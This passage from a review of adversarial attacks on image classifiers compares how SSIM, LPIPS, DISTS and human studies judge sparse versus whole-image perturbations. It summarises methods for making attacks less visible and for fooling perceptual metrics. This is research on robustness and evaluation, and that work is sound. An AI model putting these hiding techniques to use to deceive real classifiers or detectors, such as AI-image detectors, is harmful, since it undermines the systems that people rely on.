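Grouping the 12 changed pixels raises the score further. In a 3 × 4 block, they affect only 182 windows, and even if the SSIM in all of those fell to 0, the average would be 0.996. Averaging also dilutes the effect of patches. The conspicuous patches in *IAP*'s tests had an SSIM of almost 0, but that score was for the patch alone. The average over the whole photograph, 86% of which was unchanged, would be roughly 0.85.

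SSIM scores from different papers may not be comparable. Guo and colleagues give the constants as 0.01 and 0.03, which are the usual values before the standard formula squares them. If a program used them unsquared on pixel values from 0 to 1, adding one bright dot to a flat window would give a score of 0.94 instead of 0.30. Guo and colleagues also average SSIM over successful attacks only, so failed attacks don't affect the score.

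### LPIPS and DISTS

LPIPS compares the features that a trained image classifier extracts from the two images. Zhang, Isola and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run both images through a network such as AlexNet or VGG, and record the outputs of several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, treat the values of all the channels as a vector and scale it to length 1.
3. Subtract the two images' vectors, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, and add up the squares.
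4. Average the result over all positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

An LPIPS score of 0 means no measured difference. Suppose a layer has two channels, both with weight 1, and their values at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Scaling each pair to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the squared difference is 0.08. If the layer has 100 positions and the others don't change, the layer adds the average over all positions, 0.0008, to the score. LPIPS therefore dilutes local changes as SSIM does, although a changed pixel can affect features over a wide area in the deeper layers.

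The weights come from human judgements. Participants saw a 64 × 64 patch and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. For VGG, training on these choices sets 1,472 weights and leaves the network unchanged. A dot of a given size covers 12 times as much of a 64 × 64 patch as of a 224 × 224 photograph.

DISTS also uses VGG features, but compares each feature map as a whole. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, add the image's own three colour channels to the network's maps, for a total of 1,475. For each pair of maps, they compute two fractions like those in SSIM. One compares the means, which describe texture, and the other uses the variances and covariance to compare structure. The score is

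DISTS = 1 − Σ (αⱼ · textureⱼ + βⱼ · structureⱼ)

where the weights α and β add up to 1. Ding and colleagues chose them to match human quality ratings and to give low scores to two patches cut from the same texture. Replacing one stretch of grass with another therefore changes DISTS little, while PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS treat it as serious damage.

Because DISTS uses statistics of whole maps, it can't show where the image got worse. In the colour channels, it hardly distinguishes the dots from the noise in the table. If a channel has a variance of 2,500 and the changes are unrelated to the picture, each perturbation adds about 4 to the variance and gives a structure term of 0.999. Any large difference in score must come from the network's features.

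### How the scores change with the limit

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured LPIPS and SSIM for whole-image attacks. They perturbed 24,000 real and AI-generated pictures to mislead detectors of AI-generated images, using three L-infinity limits. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of both measures over the images. The last column gives the lowest possible PSNR at each limit, which occurs when every pixel value changes by the full limit.

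| Limit | LPIPS | SSIM | Lowest possible PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 30.1 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 24.0 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 | 18.0 |

Both scores worsen steadily as the limit rises, but not in proportion to it. The first doubling of the limit multiplies LPIPS by 2.7 and the second by 1.7. The standard deviations are large, so the same limit can produce very different scores on different pictures. Eddoubi and colleagues don't call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because a low LPIPS means only that the measured distortion is low.

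The mean SSIM at 8/255 is 0.85, about the same as the estimate above for a photograph with a conspicuous patch. An SSIM of 0.85 can therefore result from faint noise everywhere or an obvious object in one place.

### Attacks that optimise a measure

An attacker can use these measures to guide the search as well as to judge the result. Hameed and György replaced the usual norm with SSIM. The full formula is hard to optimise, so they set a separate minimum for each of its two fractions, for example 0.99 on CIFAR-10. The attack minimises the classification loss plus a penalty for each violated minimum, and the penalties grow for as long as the violation lasts.

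Perturbations of nearly the same size can differ in how much they distort an image. In one example, an attack that penalises the L1 and L2 norms left a handwritten 3 almost unrecognisable, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.39. When the SSIM attack started from that result, it produced a readable 3 with an SSIM of 0.58. The two perturbations were almost the same size in L1 (10.95 and 10.88), L2 (2.69 and 2.67) and L-infinity (1.0 and 0.99).

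A simpler method uses the existing PGD attack, which produces a series of images. The attacker can keep the successful image with the highest SSIM instead of the last one. On three CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, this raised the share of successful images with an SSIM of at least 0.8 by 6 to 11 percentage points.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, limited attacks by LPIPS instead. Their version of PGD uses the matrix J, which describes how the network's features respond to small changes in each coordinate. For a small LPIPS budget, the best step is proportional to

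(JᵀJ)⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss. If JᵀJ had nonzero entries only on its diagonal, this would be the earlier rule of dividing each gradient entry by its visibility weight. The other entries describe how changes to different pixels combine, which a map of separate weights can't do. The exact step takes too much computation for a real image, so the attack approximates it.

Their stronger attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), maximises

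L(x + δ) − λ · max(0, d − ε)

where L is the classification loss, d is the LPIPS distance and ε is the limit. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows beyond it. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, LPA reduced the accuracy of the most resistant model to 2.4%. Laidlaw and colleagues note that patch attacks may be visible and so fall outside the set of changes they wanted to cover.

*DASH* uses SSIM to combine ten existing attacks, including FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack. Each attack produces an altered image, and the program takes a weighted average of them. The result becomes the starting image for another round. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

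1.3 · p + (1 − SSIM)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The table shows results for one CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks. AdvAD and DiffAttack are two recent attacks designed to produce changes that people don't see.

| Attack | Success | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 99.8% | 0.932 | 0.016 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.8% | 0.954 | 0.021 |
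| AdvAD | 66.8% | 0.831 | 0.027 |
| DiffAttack | 82.8% | 0.814 | 0.040 |

### Judging an attack by the score it optimised

When an attack maximises SSIM, a high SSIM shows that the optimisation worked but is weak evidence that the changes are hard to see. Every measure misses some visible changes, and an attacker searching among high-scoring images will tend to find those changes if they help to fool the classifier. The same score can therefore be weaker evidence after optimisation than after an ordinary distortion, such as file compression.

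Hameed and György tested attacks on three CIFAR-10 models. Against the most resistant model, the SSIM attack succeeded 20 percentage points more often than the norm-based attack when the altered image had to have a structural similarity (SSIM) of at least 0.9 to the original. That comparison favours the SSIM attack, which was built to meet this requirement. They could still see some changes in images with an SSIM of 0.95 or more.

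DASH scored better than AdvAD and DiffAttack on both SSIM and LPIPS, but its lower LPIPS is better evidence that its changes are harder to see, because it optimises SSIM and not LPIPS. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which limits the L2 norm, had a higher SSIM than DASH on all three CIFAR-10 models, even though DASH optimises SSIM, because DASH also has to balance SSIM against fooling the model. DASH still had a lower LPIPS, so the choice of measure can decide which of two equally successful attacks appears better hidden.

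A similar problem arises in what Laidlaw and colleagues call a self-bounded attack, where the network under attack also computes LPIPS. The attacker then tries to change the network's answer while keeping its internal features nearly the same. The features that matter to that network may not match what people see, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a separate AlexNet to set the limit in their main tests.

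### Small changes that mislead the measures

LPIPS and DISTS use neural networks, so adversarial perturbations can affect them too. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this on 12,227 sets of 64 × 64 image patches. Each set had an original and two distorted copies, and everyone asked had judged the same copy to be closer to the original. Ghildyal and Liu then perturbed that copy until the measure ranked it farther from the original than the other copy.

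The table gives the share of rankings that the attacks reversed, counting only those that had agreed with people. PGD could change each value by up to about four steps. The images for the last column were made by attacking only the AlexNet version of LPIPS, with a combination of PGD and slight shifts in pixel positions, and then tested on the other measures.

| Measure | One pixel | PGD | Attack on LPIPS with AlexNet |
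|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 82% | 78% | n/a |
| LPIPS with VGG | 66% | 88% | 43% |
| DISTS | 67% | 21% | 33% |
| L2 | 43% | 24% | 12% |
| SSIM | 18% | 54% | 26% |

Changing a single pixel rarely reversed SSIM's rankings, probably because one pixel affects few windows, but faint noise reversed more than half of them. DISTS was much more robust to the noise than to the single-pixel change. Using only one of these measures could therefore bias a comparison between whole-image and sparse attacks.

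These tests made the measures overstate the difference. Ghildyal and Liu considered the perturbations imperceptible, but based that judgement on inspection and the size of the error. One pixel of any colour can be visible in such a small patch, so some increase in the score may be correct. The reversed ranking is still a mistake if people would keep choosing the same copy.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) found a similar weakness by searching for perturbations that raise LPIPS as much as possible. With no value changing by more than 0.05, or about 13/255, nearly all the ImageNet pictures they tested scored above 0.5. They call changes of this size nearly imperceptible, which is doubtful, since such noise can show in flat areas. RAID's images averaged only 0.24 with a larger limit of 16/255, but those attacks targeted detectors, not LPIPS.

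An attacker who wants to hide a change needs the opposite error, a good score for a visible difference. Ding and colleagues found an example while testing DISTS, when they adjusted random noise to minimise its LPIPS distance from a photograph. The result recovered most of the picture but had visible flaws. Minimising DISTS instead recovered the photograph, which they attribute to the measure's inclusion of the original colour values. Without those, two different images could have the same features.

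### Held-out measures and more robust versions

One remedy is to report a measure that the attack didn't optimise. It should also work differently from the optimised one, because errors can carry over between related measures. In Ghildyal and Liu's tests, the attack on the AlexNet version of LPIPS reversed 43% of the rankings by the VGG version but only 12% of those by L2. A low VGG score is therefore not fully independent evidence if the attacker used AlexNet.

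Researchers have also tried to make LPIPS more resistant to attack. E-LPIPS averages the score over many randomly transformed copies of the images, and ST-LPIPS modifies the network so that small shifts affect the score less. The same transferred attack reversed 33% of E-LPIPS's rankings. For ST-LPIPS, it reversed 13% with AlexNet and 23% with VGG.

Ghazanfari and colleagues applied adversarial training to LPIPS to produce R-LPIPS. For distortions produced by neural networks, LPIPS agreed with 83.5% of human choices, but with only 70.0% when the researchers perturbed one of the two copies. Agreement for R-LPIPS fell less, from 83.0% to 75.2%. For traditional distortions such as noise and blur, R-LPIPS agreed with people less often than LPIPS before the attack (70.9% versus 74.6%) but more often after it (66.3% versus 64.2%).

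R-LPIPS also stayed well below 0.5 on images designed to raise it. This result is less convincing, because a measure that gave every image a low score would do the same. The threshold of 0.5 comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose version of LPIPS takes a square root and has no learned weights, so it may not apply to R-LPIPS. Training a measure to be insensitive to small perturbations could also make it insensitive to faint noise that people can see.

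### Using the scores to compare whole-image and sparse attacks

| Measure | What a good score shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MSE and PSNR | The total squared change is small | A few large changes, and noise in flat areas |
| SSIM | Most windows keep their brightness and pattern | A small region with severe damage |
| LPIPS | The network's features change little on average | A local change, or one chosen to leave those features alone |
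| DISTS | The overall texture and structure are similar | Where the damage is, and rearranged texture |

Scores are most informative for comparing perturbations of the same kind. For example, if two whole-image attacks have the same PSNR, a higher SSIM for one suggests that its noise is better placed. When a whole-image attack is compared with a sparse one, the average score may depend more on how much of the image changed than on how visible the change is.

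Reporting the SSIM of the worst window as well as the average would help. On the flat grey image, the 12 dots have a higher average SSIM than the noise, at 0.98 compared with 0.94, but their lowest window scores only 0.30, compared with about 0.94 for the noise. For a patch, the score inside the changed region, as in *IAP*, serves the same purpose. However, the worst window may be too strict a measure for a sparse attack if people overlook one odd pixel in a busy picture.

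All four measures also require the original image, which a viewer usually doesn't have. A small shift in the colour of a whole wall could lower a score even if nobody would think the wall looked wrong, while a viewer can spot an out-of-place dot on the wall without seeing the original.

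## What do people notice?

How easily people notice a change depends on its size, location and pattern, and on whether they can compare it with the original. Several experiments have measured these effects, but most tested noise over the whole image, conspicuous patches or large colour changes, so they give little direct evidence about well-hidden sparse attacks.

### Small changes that turn one digit into another

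*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested whether images that are close according to a norm also look alike. Separate groups of people named what each picture showed, choosing from ten labels. If most people label an altered picture differently from the original, the two don't look alike.

One group saw original images and another saw ordinary adversarial images. A third saw images changed by a similar amount, but designed to mislead people as well as the classifier. Each participant labelled 25 images. Sharif and colleagues' abstract gives 299 participants, but the full text lists 399, with 201 in the L0 test and 99 in each of the others. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

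| Size of the change | Images | Originals | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 distance of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity distance of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the L0 test, a researcher edited 75 digits by hand so that both people and the classifier should misread them. The edits changed an average of about 35 of the 784 pixels in each image, slightly fewer than JSMA changed in its successful attacks. For the other two tests, the researchers steered gradient attacks towards images with low structural similarity (SSIM) to the original.

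Conversely, two images can look alike even when the norm of their difference is large. In two CIFAR-10 examples, slightly rotating and shifting the picture changed at least 3,010 of its 3,072 coordinates, but it still looked much the same. A small norm is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for two images to look alike.

But naming the object is a crude test of visibility, because people can recognise a dog through obvious noise. An L2 distance of 6 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a typical change of about 28/255 per coordinate. The 89% in the table shows that people could still identify the objects, but it doesn't show whether they noticed the noise.

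### The smallest change people can see

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured how strong a change must be before people notice it. Each trial began with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. The right arrow key made the change one step stronger, and the left arrow key undid a step. Participants submitted the picture when it became just noticeably different. They had to remember the original but could go back to it at any time.

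Sen and colleagues altered each photograph in ten ways. The photographs had 299 × 299 pixels with three color values each, or 268,203 coordinates. Eight of the alterations changed 1, 288, 30,603 or all of the coordinates, each by the same amount, up to 128 steps of 1/255. They raised values below 128 and lowered the rest. The other two added increasing amounts of FGSM or PGD noise, computed for the network Inception-v3.

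Sen and colleagues recruited 68 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. To check that the workers were paying attention, the researchers added four trials in which a picture suddenly became very noisy at the twentieth step. They excluded anyone who stopped outside steps 18 to 22 in any of these trials, which left 42 people. The table gives some of their median thresholds.

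| Photograph | What changed | Coordinates | Median change when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red channel of scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red channel of pixels around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | All channels in an 8 × 12 box | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | All channels in a 101 × 101 box | 30,603 | 12 |
| Panda | Red channel of scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All channels of 96 scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
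| Panda | All channels in a 101 × 101 box | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | Everything | 268,203 | 9.5 |

Sen and colleagues expected people to notice the changes around the cat's eyes sooner because people look there. But those changes were also closer together than the scattered ones, so clustering may partly explain the difference between 37 and 62. On the panda, changing all three channels of 96 pixels was easier to see than changing only red in three times as many pixels. Red contributes about 30% of a pixel's brightness, so changing all three channels in the same direction alters brightness more than three times as much as changing red alone.

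Many people never noticed a change to a single coordinate. In about 51% of these trials, participants gave up after reaching the maximum of 128 steps. Only the red channel changed in these trials. A real one-pixel attack can change all three channels, and by more than 128 steps, so we can't conclude that half of people would miss one.

### Why no pixel norm fits

If people judged changes by a pixel norm, every just noticeable change to the same photograph would have the same norm. This can be tested without knowing the threshold or which norm people use. When s coordinates each change by a, the norm for any p above zero is

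a · s^(1/p)

The scattered changes and the changes around the cat's eyes both had s = 288, so for any p above 0 their norms are equal only if a is equal. At the threshold, the median a was 62 for the scattered changes and 37 for those around the eyes, which made the scattered perturbation about 1.7 times as large in every such norm. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p-value = 0.0000095). L0 needs a separate argument because it ignores the size of each change. If visibility depended only on L0, 288 changed coordinates would be either always visible or never visible, but people noticed them only once the changes were large enough.

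The panda results contradict the norms in another way. People noticed the change to the 101 × 101 box at 6 steps, but the whole-image change only at 9.5. The whole-image change included everything in the box and more, so at the same strength it was at least as large in every norm, and people should have noticed it no later than the box. Sen and colleagues suggest that the panda's black and white fur made the border of the box stand out. If they are right, extending a change beyond a region can make it harder to notice by removing its outline.

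Even when the whole image changes, the pattern of the change affects whether people notice it. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020) also report in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* that, in the same experiment, people noticed FGSM noise on the panda at only 4 steps, less than half the threshold for the other whole-image change. FGSM can push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which makes the picture grainy. The other change usually moves neighbouring pixels together, because they tend to be similarly light or dark.

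### Why the 3-norm came closest

The two boxes on the cat show why a norm between L2 and L-infinity fitted best. The larger box had about 106 times as many coordinates as the smaller one, and its threshold was about a third as high. The table compares this drop with the one expected under each norm.

| Norm | Predicted threshold for the large box, given 35 for the small one |
|---|---|
| L1 | 0.3 |
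| L2 | 3.4 |
| L3 | 7.4 |
| L-infinity | 35 |
| Measured | 12 |

The 3-norm came closest to matching this pair, although p of about 4.4 would match it exactly. To compare the measures across all ten kinds of change, Sen and colleagues divided each distance by the original image's size on the same measure. They then looked for the measure whose values at the threshold varied least. The 3-norm did better than the other pixel norms, SSIM, the features of Inception-v3, and earth mover's distance, which measures the work needed to turn one set of pixel values into another.

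The 2020 paper used a simpler test, dividing the largest median distance at the threshold by the smallest. A perfect measure would score 1.

| Photograph | L2 | L3 | L-infinity | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 143 | 17.8 | 14.0 | 27,913 |
| Macaw | 96 | 11.9 | 14.3 | 56,933 |
| Cat | 90 | 11.2 | 14.0 | 11,786 |

The 3-norm was best on two photographs and L-infinity on the third. These results leave out trials in which people gave up. Counting those trials and using the first quartile instead of the median changed the scores but not which norm was best on each photograph. SSIM probably did badly because changing one coordinate hardly affects its average.

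The network features failed for a different reason. On the macaw image, just-noticeable PGD noise was 13.6 units from the original in feature space, while just-noticeable red dots were 1.8 units away. PGD had targeted the same network, so a large effect on its features doesn't mean people saw a large change.

If visibility followed the 3-norm exactly, an attacker could change 1,000 times as many coordinates, each by a tenth as much, without making the change more visible. The total change would be 100 times as large, which favours spreading it out. But this is an average from three photographs, and position and pattern make a large difference. The participants were also looking for changes and could switch back and forth between versions of a picture, which probably made small changes easier to find than in ordinary viewing.

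### Noise compared with conspicuous patches

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger study of 20 attacks on six image collections. It collected 1,526 responses from computer science students at three institutions, each covering about 20 images or pairs. In the first experiment, students saw an original and an altered image side by side and decided whether they were identical. In the second, they saw three unaltered examples from the same collection and judged whether other images looked suspicious. In the third, they had no examples.

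Students in the side-by-side experiment detected patches 92.7% of the time and noise-based evasion attacks such as FGSM and PGD 62.0% of the time, even though the noise was usually capped at 8/255. They detected Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises the L2 norm, only 23.3% of the time.

The result for patches doesn't apply to sparse attacks in general. All the patches were backdoor triggers, which the attacker teaches a model to recognise by tampering with its training or its internal structure. They included a small black-and-white square, a picture of a mug and a watermark. Such triggers work best when they are distinctive. The study didn't include any sparse evasion attack that tried to change as few pixels as possible.

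The patches also produced much larger squared error. Their average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as squared error rises, was 17 to 25 decibels, compared with 30 to 44 for the noise-based evasion attacks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a patch is easier to see than noise with the same squared error. People rarely spotted the carefully hidden patches in the test of *IAP* described earlier, so a patch's shape doesn't always make it noticeable.

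How noticeable a change was also depended on the picture. Small patches were harder to spot on ImageNet photographs than on tiny images, where a patch of the same size covers more of the picture. Noise was harder to see in complex scenes, as expected from contrast masking. Students easily detected most attacks on computer-generated digits with plain backgrounds, regardless of the type of change.

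### Which measures agree with people?

Liu and colleagues also compared the detection rates with 24 measures of image similarity or quality. The table gives rank correlations for seven of them. Higher PSNR and SSIM scores mean the images are more alike, so these scores should correlate negatively with detection rates. The last column covers only noise-based attacks, including some backdoors.

| Measure | Side by side | Unaltered examples | No examples | Noise only, unaltered examples |
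|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.80 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
| L-infinity | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| L1 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| L0 | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.74 |

Most of these measures predicted detection well when students could see the original, but less well when they couldn't. PSNR did as well as SSIM and LPIPS in the side-by-side test, even though it doesn't account for where the changes are. This may be because the attacks differed so much in strength that a simple measure was enough to rank them.

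Across all the attacks, the number of changed pixels (L0) was a poor guide to how visible an attack was. The correlation was slightly negative because the patches changed the fewest pixels but were the easiest to see. With only 23 attack settings, correlations this weak could also be due to chance. Among noise-based attacks, those that changed more pixels tended to be easier to detect. L-infinity was almost useless as a guide within that group, probably because most of the attacks capped it at the same value.

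Liu and colleagues still list a small changed area among the things that help an attack escape notice, and cite tiny patches on ImageNet. This is compatible with the correlations, because a smaller patch is harder to see than a larger one but can still be more obvious than faint noise over the whole picture.

Laidlaw and colleagues found closer agreement between LPIPS and people. They showed Mechanical Turk workers an original and an altered photograph for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen between them, and asked whether the two were the same. The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each, with about 14,000 answers for 2,800 pairs. Workers called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time, so they seem to have paid attention. (Liu and colleagues gave up on Mechanical Turk after a trial in which workers' answers were almost random.)

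Each attack's average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Even an untrained network predicted the answers better than L2. The attacks included L2 and L-infinity noise, recolouring, small distortions of shape and changes to the data that JPEG files store, but no sparse or patch attacks. The result therefore doesn't show that LPIPS can compare faint noise with a few bright dots.

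Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) got a much less favourable result with *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing how natural altered images look. They tested six unrestricted attacks, which may make large changes as long as the picture looks natural. Three attacks changed colours, and three used diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The 346 participants had passed a colour-blindness test and shown that they understood the task. Each rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), without being told which was which.

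People could tell the altered photographs from the real ones for all six attacks. The real photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, depending on the experiment, and the altered ones between −1.69 and −0.52. Fazlija and colleagues would have called an attack imperceptible only with statistical evidence that the two averages were within 0.2 points of each other. This is a stricter test than failing to find a difference, which can happen because a study is too small.

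Of 15 measures that compare an altered image with the original, TOPIQ, which uses a neural network to score image quality, correlated most consistently with people's ratings of individual images. But the correlation rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for three of the attacks. A separate ranking that combined eight automatic measures put an attack called Natural Color Fool first, although people rated its images as the least natural.

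The correlations of 0.94 and 0.3 are not directly comparable. Laidlaw and colleagues averaged over many images for each attack and strength, which removes most of the variation between pictures and between people. Fazlija and colleagues tried to predict which images from a single attack looked more natural. Their participants also couldn't see the original, while TOPIQ could use it. A measure can therefore rank attacks by strength well but predict poorly whether a particular picture will arouse suspicion.

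### Viewing with and without the original

People find some changes much harder to detect when they can't see the original image. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results for all attacks combined. The last row is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, a rough measure of how well students could tell altered images from unaltered ones.

| Result | Side by side | Unaltered examples | No examples |
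|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images detected | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Unaltered images wrongly flagged | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 70.7 | 49.7 | 44.2 |

Students without examples detected more attacks than those with three examples, but their false alarms rose by even more. They were therefore more suspicious of all images, not better at finding attacks. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that the higher detection rate is evidence that attacks don't easily escape people who don't know the image collection. Much of the confusion came from unusual collections. Without examples, students wrongly flagged 48.8% of unaltered images in MNIST-M, which places digits on pieces of photographs, but less than 5.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

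Fazlija and colleagues saw a similar loss of confidence. Real photographs averaged about 0.9 to 1.0 in the experiments with four of the attacks, but only 0.59 when mixed with images from AdvPP, the hardest attack to spot. People who see convincing fakes may also start to doubt real pictures, so studies need to include unaltered images to check whether a high detection rate is meaningful.

Seeing the original image helps people most when a change is broad and looks natural without it. Students detected an Instagram-style colour filter 98.6% of the time beside the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time without it. Detection of noise-based evasion attacks fell from 62.0% to 49.4% when examples from the collection replaced the original. For patches it fell only from 92.7% to 89.0%, since people don't need the original to see that a black-and-white square is out of place. A side-by-side test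 can therefore underestimate how often people would miss a whole-image change in ordinary use, but it makes little difference for a conspicuous patch.

### The missing comparison between sparse and weighted attacks

No study described here showed people a minimal sparse attack and a weighted whole-image attack on the same photographs. Sharif and colleagues altered digits with JSMA, a sparse attack, but participants only had to name the digits. The test of *IAP* compared its patches with other patches.

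Sen and colleagues give two examples. In the cat image, altering an 8 × 12 box, about 0.1% of the pixels, made Inception-v3 classify the cat as a lynx once the change reached 20 steps, but people typically didn't notice the change until 35. In the panda image, people noticed FGSM noise at 4 steps, half the common cap of 8.

In these examples, the concentrated change was better hidden than the noise. But the examples used different photographs, and the panda result doesn't show whether noise below 4 steps would still have fooled the network. FGSM also puts equally strong noise on smooth and textured areas, which a weighted attack tries to avoid. A fair test would run both kinds of attack on the same photographs, match their success rates and include unaltered pictures to measure false alarms.

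## Which approach succeeds more often at the same level of visibility?

None of the studies in this section compares the success rates of visibility-weighted whole-image attacks and sparse attacks at the same level of visibility. The closest evidence comes from gradually spreading out a sparse attack. On ordinary models, spreading the same total change over several times as many coordinates usually lowers success by only a few percentage points, and the result scores as closer to the original on automatic measures. Some models trained to resist attacks are an exception.

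### Rules for a fair comparison

A comparison should run both attacks on the same model and images, with the same amount of computation. *AttackBench* (2024) criticises papers for comparing new attacks with older ones under different settings and with different numbers of calls to the model. It gives every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes.

The ranking can also depend on the limit at which researchers measure success, so a single success rate is not enough. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead plots the success rate across a range of limits, using attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image. If four images need changes of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the attack succeeds on 25% of them at a limit of 1, 50% at 2 and 75% at 4. When the paper compared defences this way on CIFAR-10, moving away from the standard L2 limit shifted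 17 of them by at least five places in the ranking.

Scionis and colleagues draw separate curves for L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, so they judge sparse and whole-image attacks on different scales. Comparing the two requires a horizontal axis that shows a measure of visibility that applies to both.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, drew such curves for whole-image attacks. They built each attack on one model and tested it on that model and seven others. With a cap of 16/255, PGD's images were closer to the originals than those of a stronger attack called OPS (average LPIPS of 0.155 versus 0.293), but PGD succeeded only 32% of the time, compared with 96% for OPS. When they varied the cap from 2/255 to 32/255, the stronger attacks reached 32% success with much smaller caps, and their images were then closer to the originals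 than PGD's.

Comparisons of average visibility should also use the same images for both attacks. Suppose attack A fools 60 images with an LPIPS of 0.02 each. Attack B fools the same 60 with an LPIPS of 0.01 each, plus 30 harder ones with an LPIPS of 0.06 each. B's average over its successes is 0.027, which is higher than A's, although B's changes were less visible on every image that both fooled. Averaging over only those 60 images avoids this problem.

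### Spreading out a sparse attack

Shirian and colleagues kept the L1 budget fixed and lowered the cap on the change to each coordinate, from no cap to 64/255, 32/255, 16/255, 8/255, 4/255 and 2/255. With each lower cap, the attacker could make the same total change but had to spread it over more coordinates.

The comparison covered three attacks on six standard models, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for a total of 18 combinations. The attacks were APGD-L1, FMN-L1 and SLIDE, which at each step uses only the 1% of coordinates with the largest gradient entries. Each attack ran for 100 steps. The main perturbation budgets were 4 for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet.

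The tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success was 32/255 or lower in all 18 combinations, and 8/255 or lower in 11. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success, their effective support nearly tripled, and the largest change to any coordinate fell by a median of 80%.

| Model | Attack | Cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Fall in largest change | Growth in effective support |
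|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | APGD-L1 | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 80% | 2.5 times |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SLIDE | 32/255 | 90.8% | 88.6% | 56% | 1.5 times |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | APGD-L1 | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 97% | 11 times |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 97% | 8.4 times |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | FMN-L1 | 8/255 | 89.7% | 88.8% | 84% | 3.4 times |
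| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 96% | 7.5 times |

The right cap depends on how much success the attacker is willing to lose. The median cap was 8/255 when the attack had to keep 90% or 95% of its success, but 32/255 when it had to keep 99%. When Shirian and colleagues doubled the budget, the tightest acceptable cap fell in ten of the 18 combinations and stayed the same in the rest.

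Even with a cap of 4/255, an attacker can use the whole budget of 20 on 1,275 coordinates, less than 1% of those in a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The study therefore compares very concentrated changes with moderately concentrated ones, and does not test a perturbation that covers the whole image. None of its attacks used a visibility map.

### What the cap does to similarity scores

On ResNet-50, the capped perturbations also had lower LPIPS and DISTS scores, which indicate images closer to the original. The success rates below come from this test and differ slightly from those in the previous table.

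| Attack | Cap | Success | Median LPIPS | Median DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | None | 89.4% | 0.0155 | 0.0194 |
| APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 85.5% | 0.0049 | 0.0074 |
| SLIDE | None | 86.6% | 0.0098 | 0.0126 |
| SLIDE | 8/255 | 83.7% | 0.0073 | 0.0104 |
| FMN-L1 | None | 90.1% | 0.0041 | 0.0065 |
| FMN-L1 | 8/255 | 88.6% | 0.0025 | 0.0044 |

The cap reduced LPIPS by 68% for APGD-L1 and by 26% and 38% for the other two attacks. Both measures also improved for all three attacks when Shirian and colleagues compared only images on which the capped and uncapped versions both fooled the model, so the improvement doesn't come from leaving out the hardest images.

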